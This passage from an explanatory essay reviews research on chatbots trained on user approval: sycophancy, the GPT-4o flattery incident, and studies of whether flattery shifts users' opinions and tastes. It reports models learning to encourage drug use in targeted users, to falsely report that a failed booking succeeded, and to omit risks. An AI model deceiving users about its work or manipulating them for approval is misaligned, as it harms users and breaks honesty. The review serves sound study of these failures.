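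Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive. They point out that having no incentive to change someone's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them, and that people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. Removing the incentive requires no baseline, but it does not prevent the accidental changes that short-sighted systems cause.

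### Training chatbots on users' approval

Paid judges usually compare answers to someone else's prompts, and the chatbot has no information about the judges. A user who clicks thumbs-up has just been talking to the chatbot, and the conversation may have given it a good deal of information about that user. Users' ratings are also free, so developers have a reason to train on them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what training on user feedback could teach a model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and training pushed it towards answers that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

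Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

The behaviour appeared even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, were the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training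 data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of making the trip instead.

In these settings the users' standards are fixed and the model learns to satisfy them. Another setting comes closer to changing the source of the ratings, because a user is deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumes that users who try it enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues accept that this set-up is unrealistic. The conversations also last only two turns, because training on longer ones was unstable.

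In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and several things changed at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

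Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and relied on the users' reaction. The rollout finished on 25 April. By the 27th the company saw that something was wrong, and it began restoring the earlier version on the 28th.

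Like the new reward signal, the trial before release measured whether users liked the answers, so it had the same blind spot. The trial also acted as an outer optimization loop, because a version that users liked was more likely to be released.

The problem continued after the rollback. The programmer Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

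Users still reward some of this behaviour in their ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming claims of persecution or writing every message a user sends in a romantic relationship. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also did not reliably discourage this behaviour.

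### Flattery and changed tastes

A chatbot can gain approval by giving people what they already like or by changing what they like. Suppose users approve of 60% of plain answers and 70% of flattering ones. A chatbot that switches to flattery gains ten percentage points without changing what users like. If the same users approve of only 50% of plain answers after some months of flattery, their taste has changed, which is called concept shift, and their old ratings no longer describe them.

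Training a system on immediate approval could change the people who supply its data as a by-product. The system would learn to cause that change only if training rewarded its flattery today for the approval that followed next month. Developers seldom plan for either possibility. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that most methods for training and evaluating language models assume fixed preferences, although people's goals can change over months of use.

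The GPT-4o incident is evidence that the model's flattery suited tastes users already had. The faulty version was fully available for only about three days before the rollback began, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users came to want more praise. Many people prefer a flattering chatbot after very little exposure to one. In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one.

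Flattery can also change opinions quickly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Their opinions of the quarrel changed, but a single conversation can't show whether they had come to like flattery more.

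Longer trials provide some evidence about tastes. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. On a seven-point scale, the flattering chatbot came 0.37 points closer than the neutral one to matching friends and family as a preferred source of advice. But the question was about the chatbot each person had used, so the result may only mean that people like flattery. The flattered group was also less satisfied with its contact with other people, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70, which is better evidence that its standards changed. The effect is small, and the group spent no less time with others.

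In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. The researchers assigned conversation topics at random, and the share of participants who would choose AI for discussing personal issues depended on the topic they were assigned.

| Assigned topic | Before | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
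| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The study had no group without AI, but the non-personal group serves a similar purpose, because its members used ChatGPT just as regularly and their preferences barely moved. Over the whole sample, the share who said they would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, but Shi and colleagues did not track whom they later turned to. Some of the 2,539 people who began the study dropped out or missed too many sessions, and they may have reacted differently.

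The most detailed evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it warmer or cooler. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the user. More than 2,000 British adults then each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cool ones. Yet people who had used a warm version ended the month with an intention to seek AI companionship that was about 6 points stronger. A single conversation had no significant effect on that intention a month later.

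Repeated use changed what people wanted from AI, but they didn't simply come to want more of what they had been getting. The evidence for this change is weaker than the evidence that chatbots cater to existing tastes, and it mostly concerns companionship and advice. A more direct test of whether flattery changes people's taste for it would give one group flattering answers and another group neutral ones, then have both groups rate the same set of answers.

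There is no good evidence yet that a deployed chatbot has learned to change users' tastes because doing so earns approval. The trials by Kirk et al. and Ibrahim et al. could not test this because the researchers fixed each chatbot's behaviour in advance. Such learning may become more likely if developers train for longer-term results. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

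That could correct for flattery that people later regret, but it could also reveal the incentive that immediate ratings hide, as it did for the long-horizon recommender. The result depends largely on how a developer measures satisfaction. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings after a month would have given a developer less reason to make the chatbot warm than ratings on the first day. The desire for more AI companionship was a reason to keep the warmth, and a developer who counted return visits as satisfaction might have done so.
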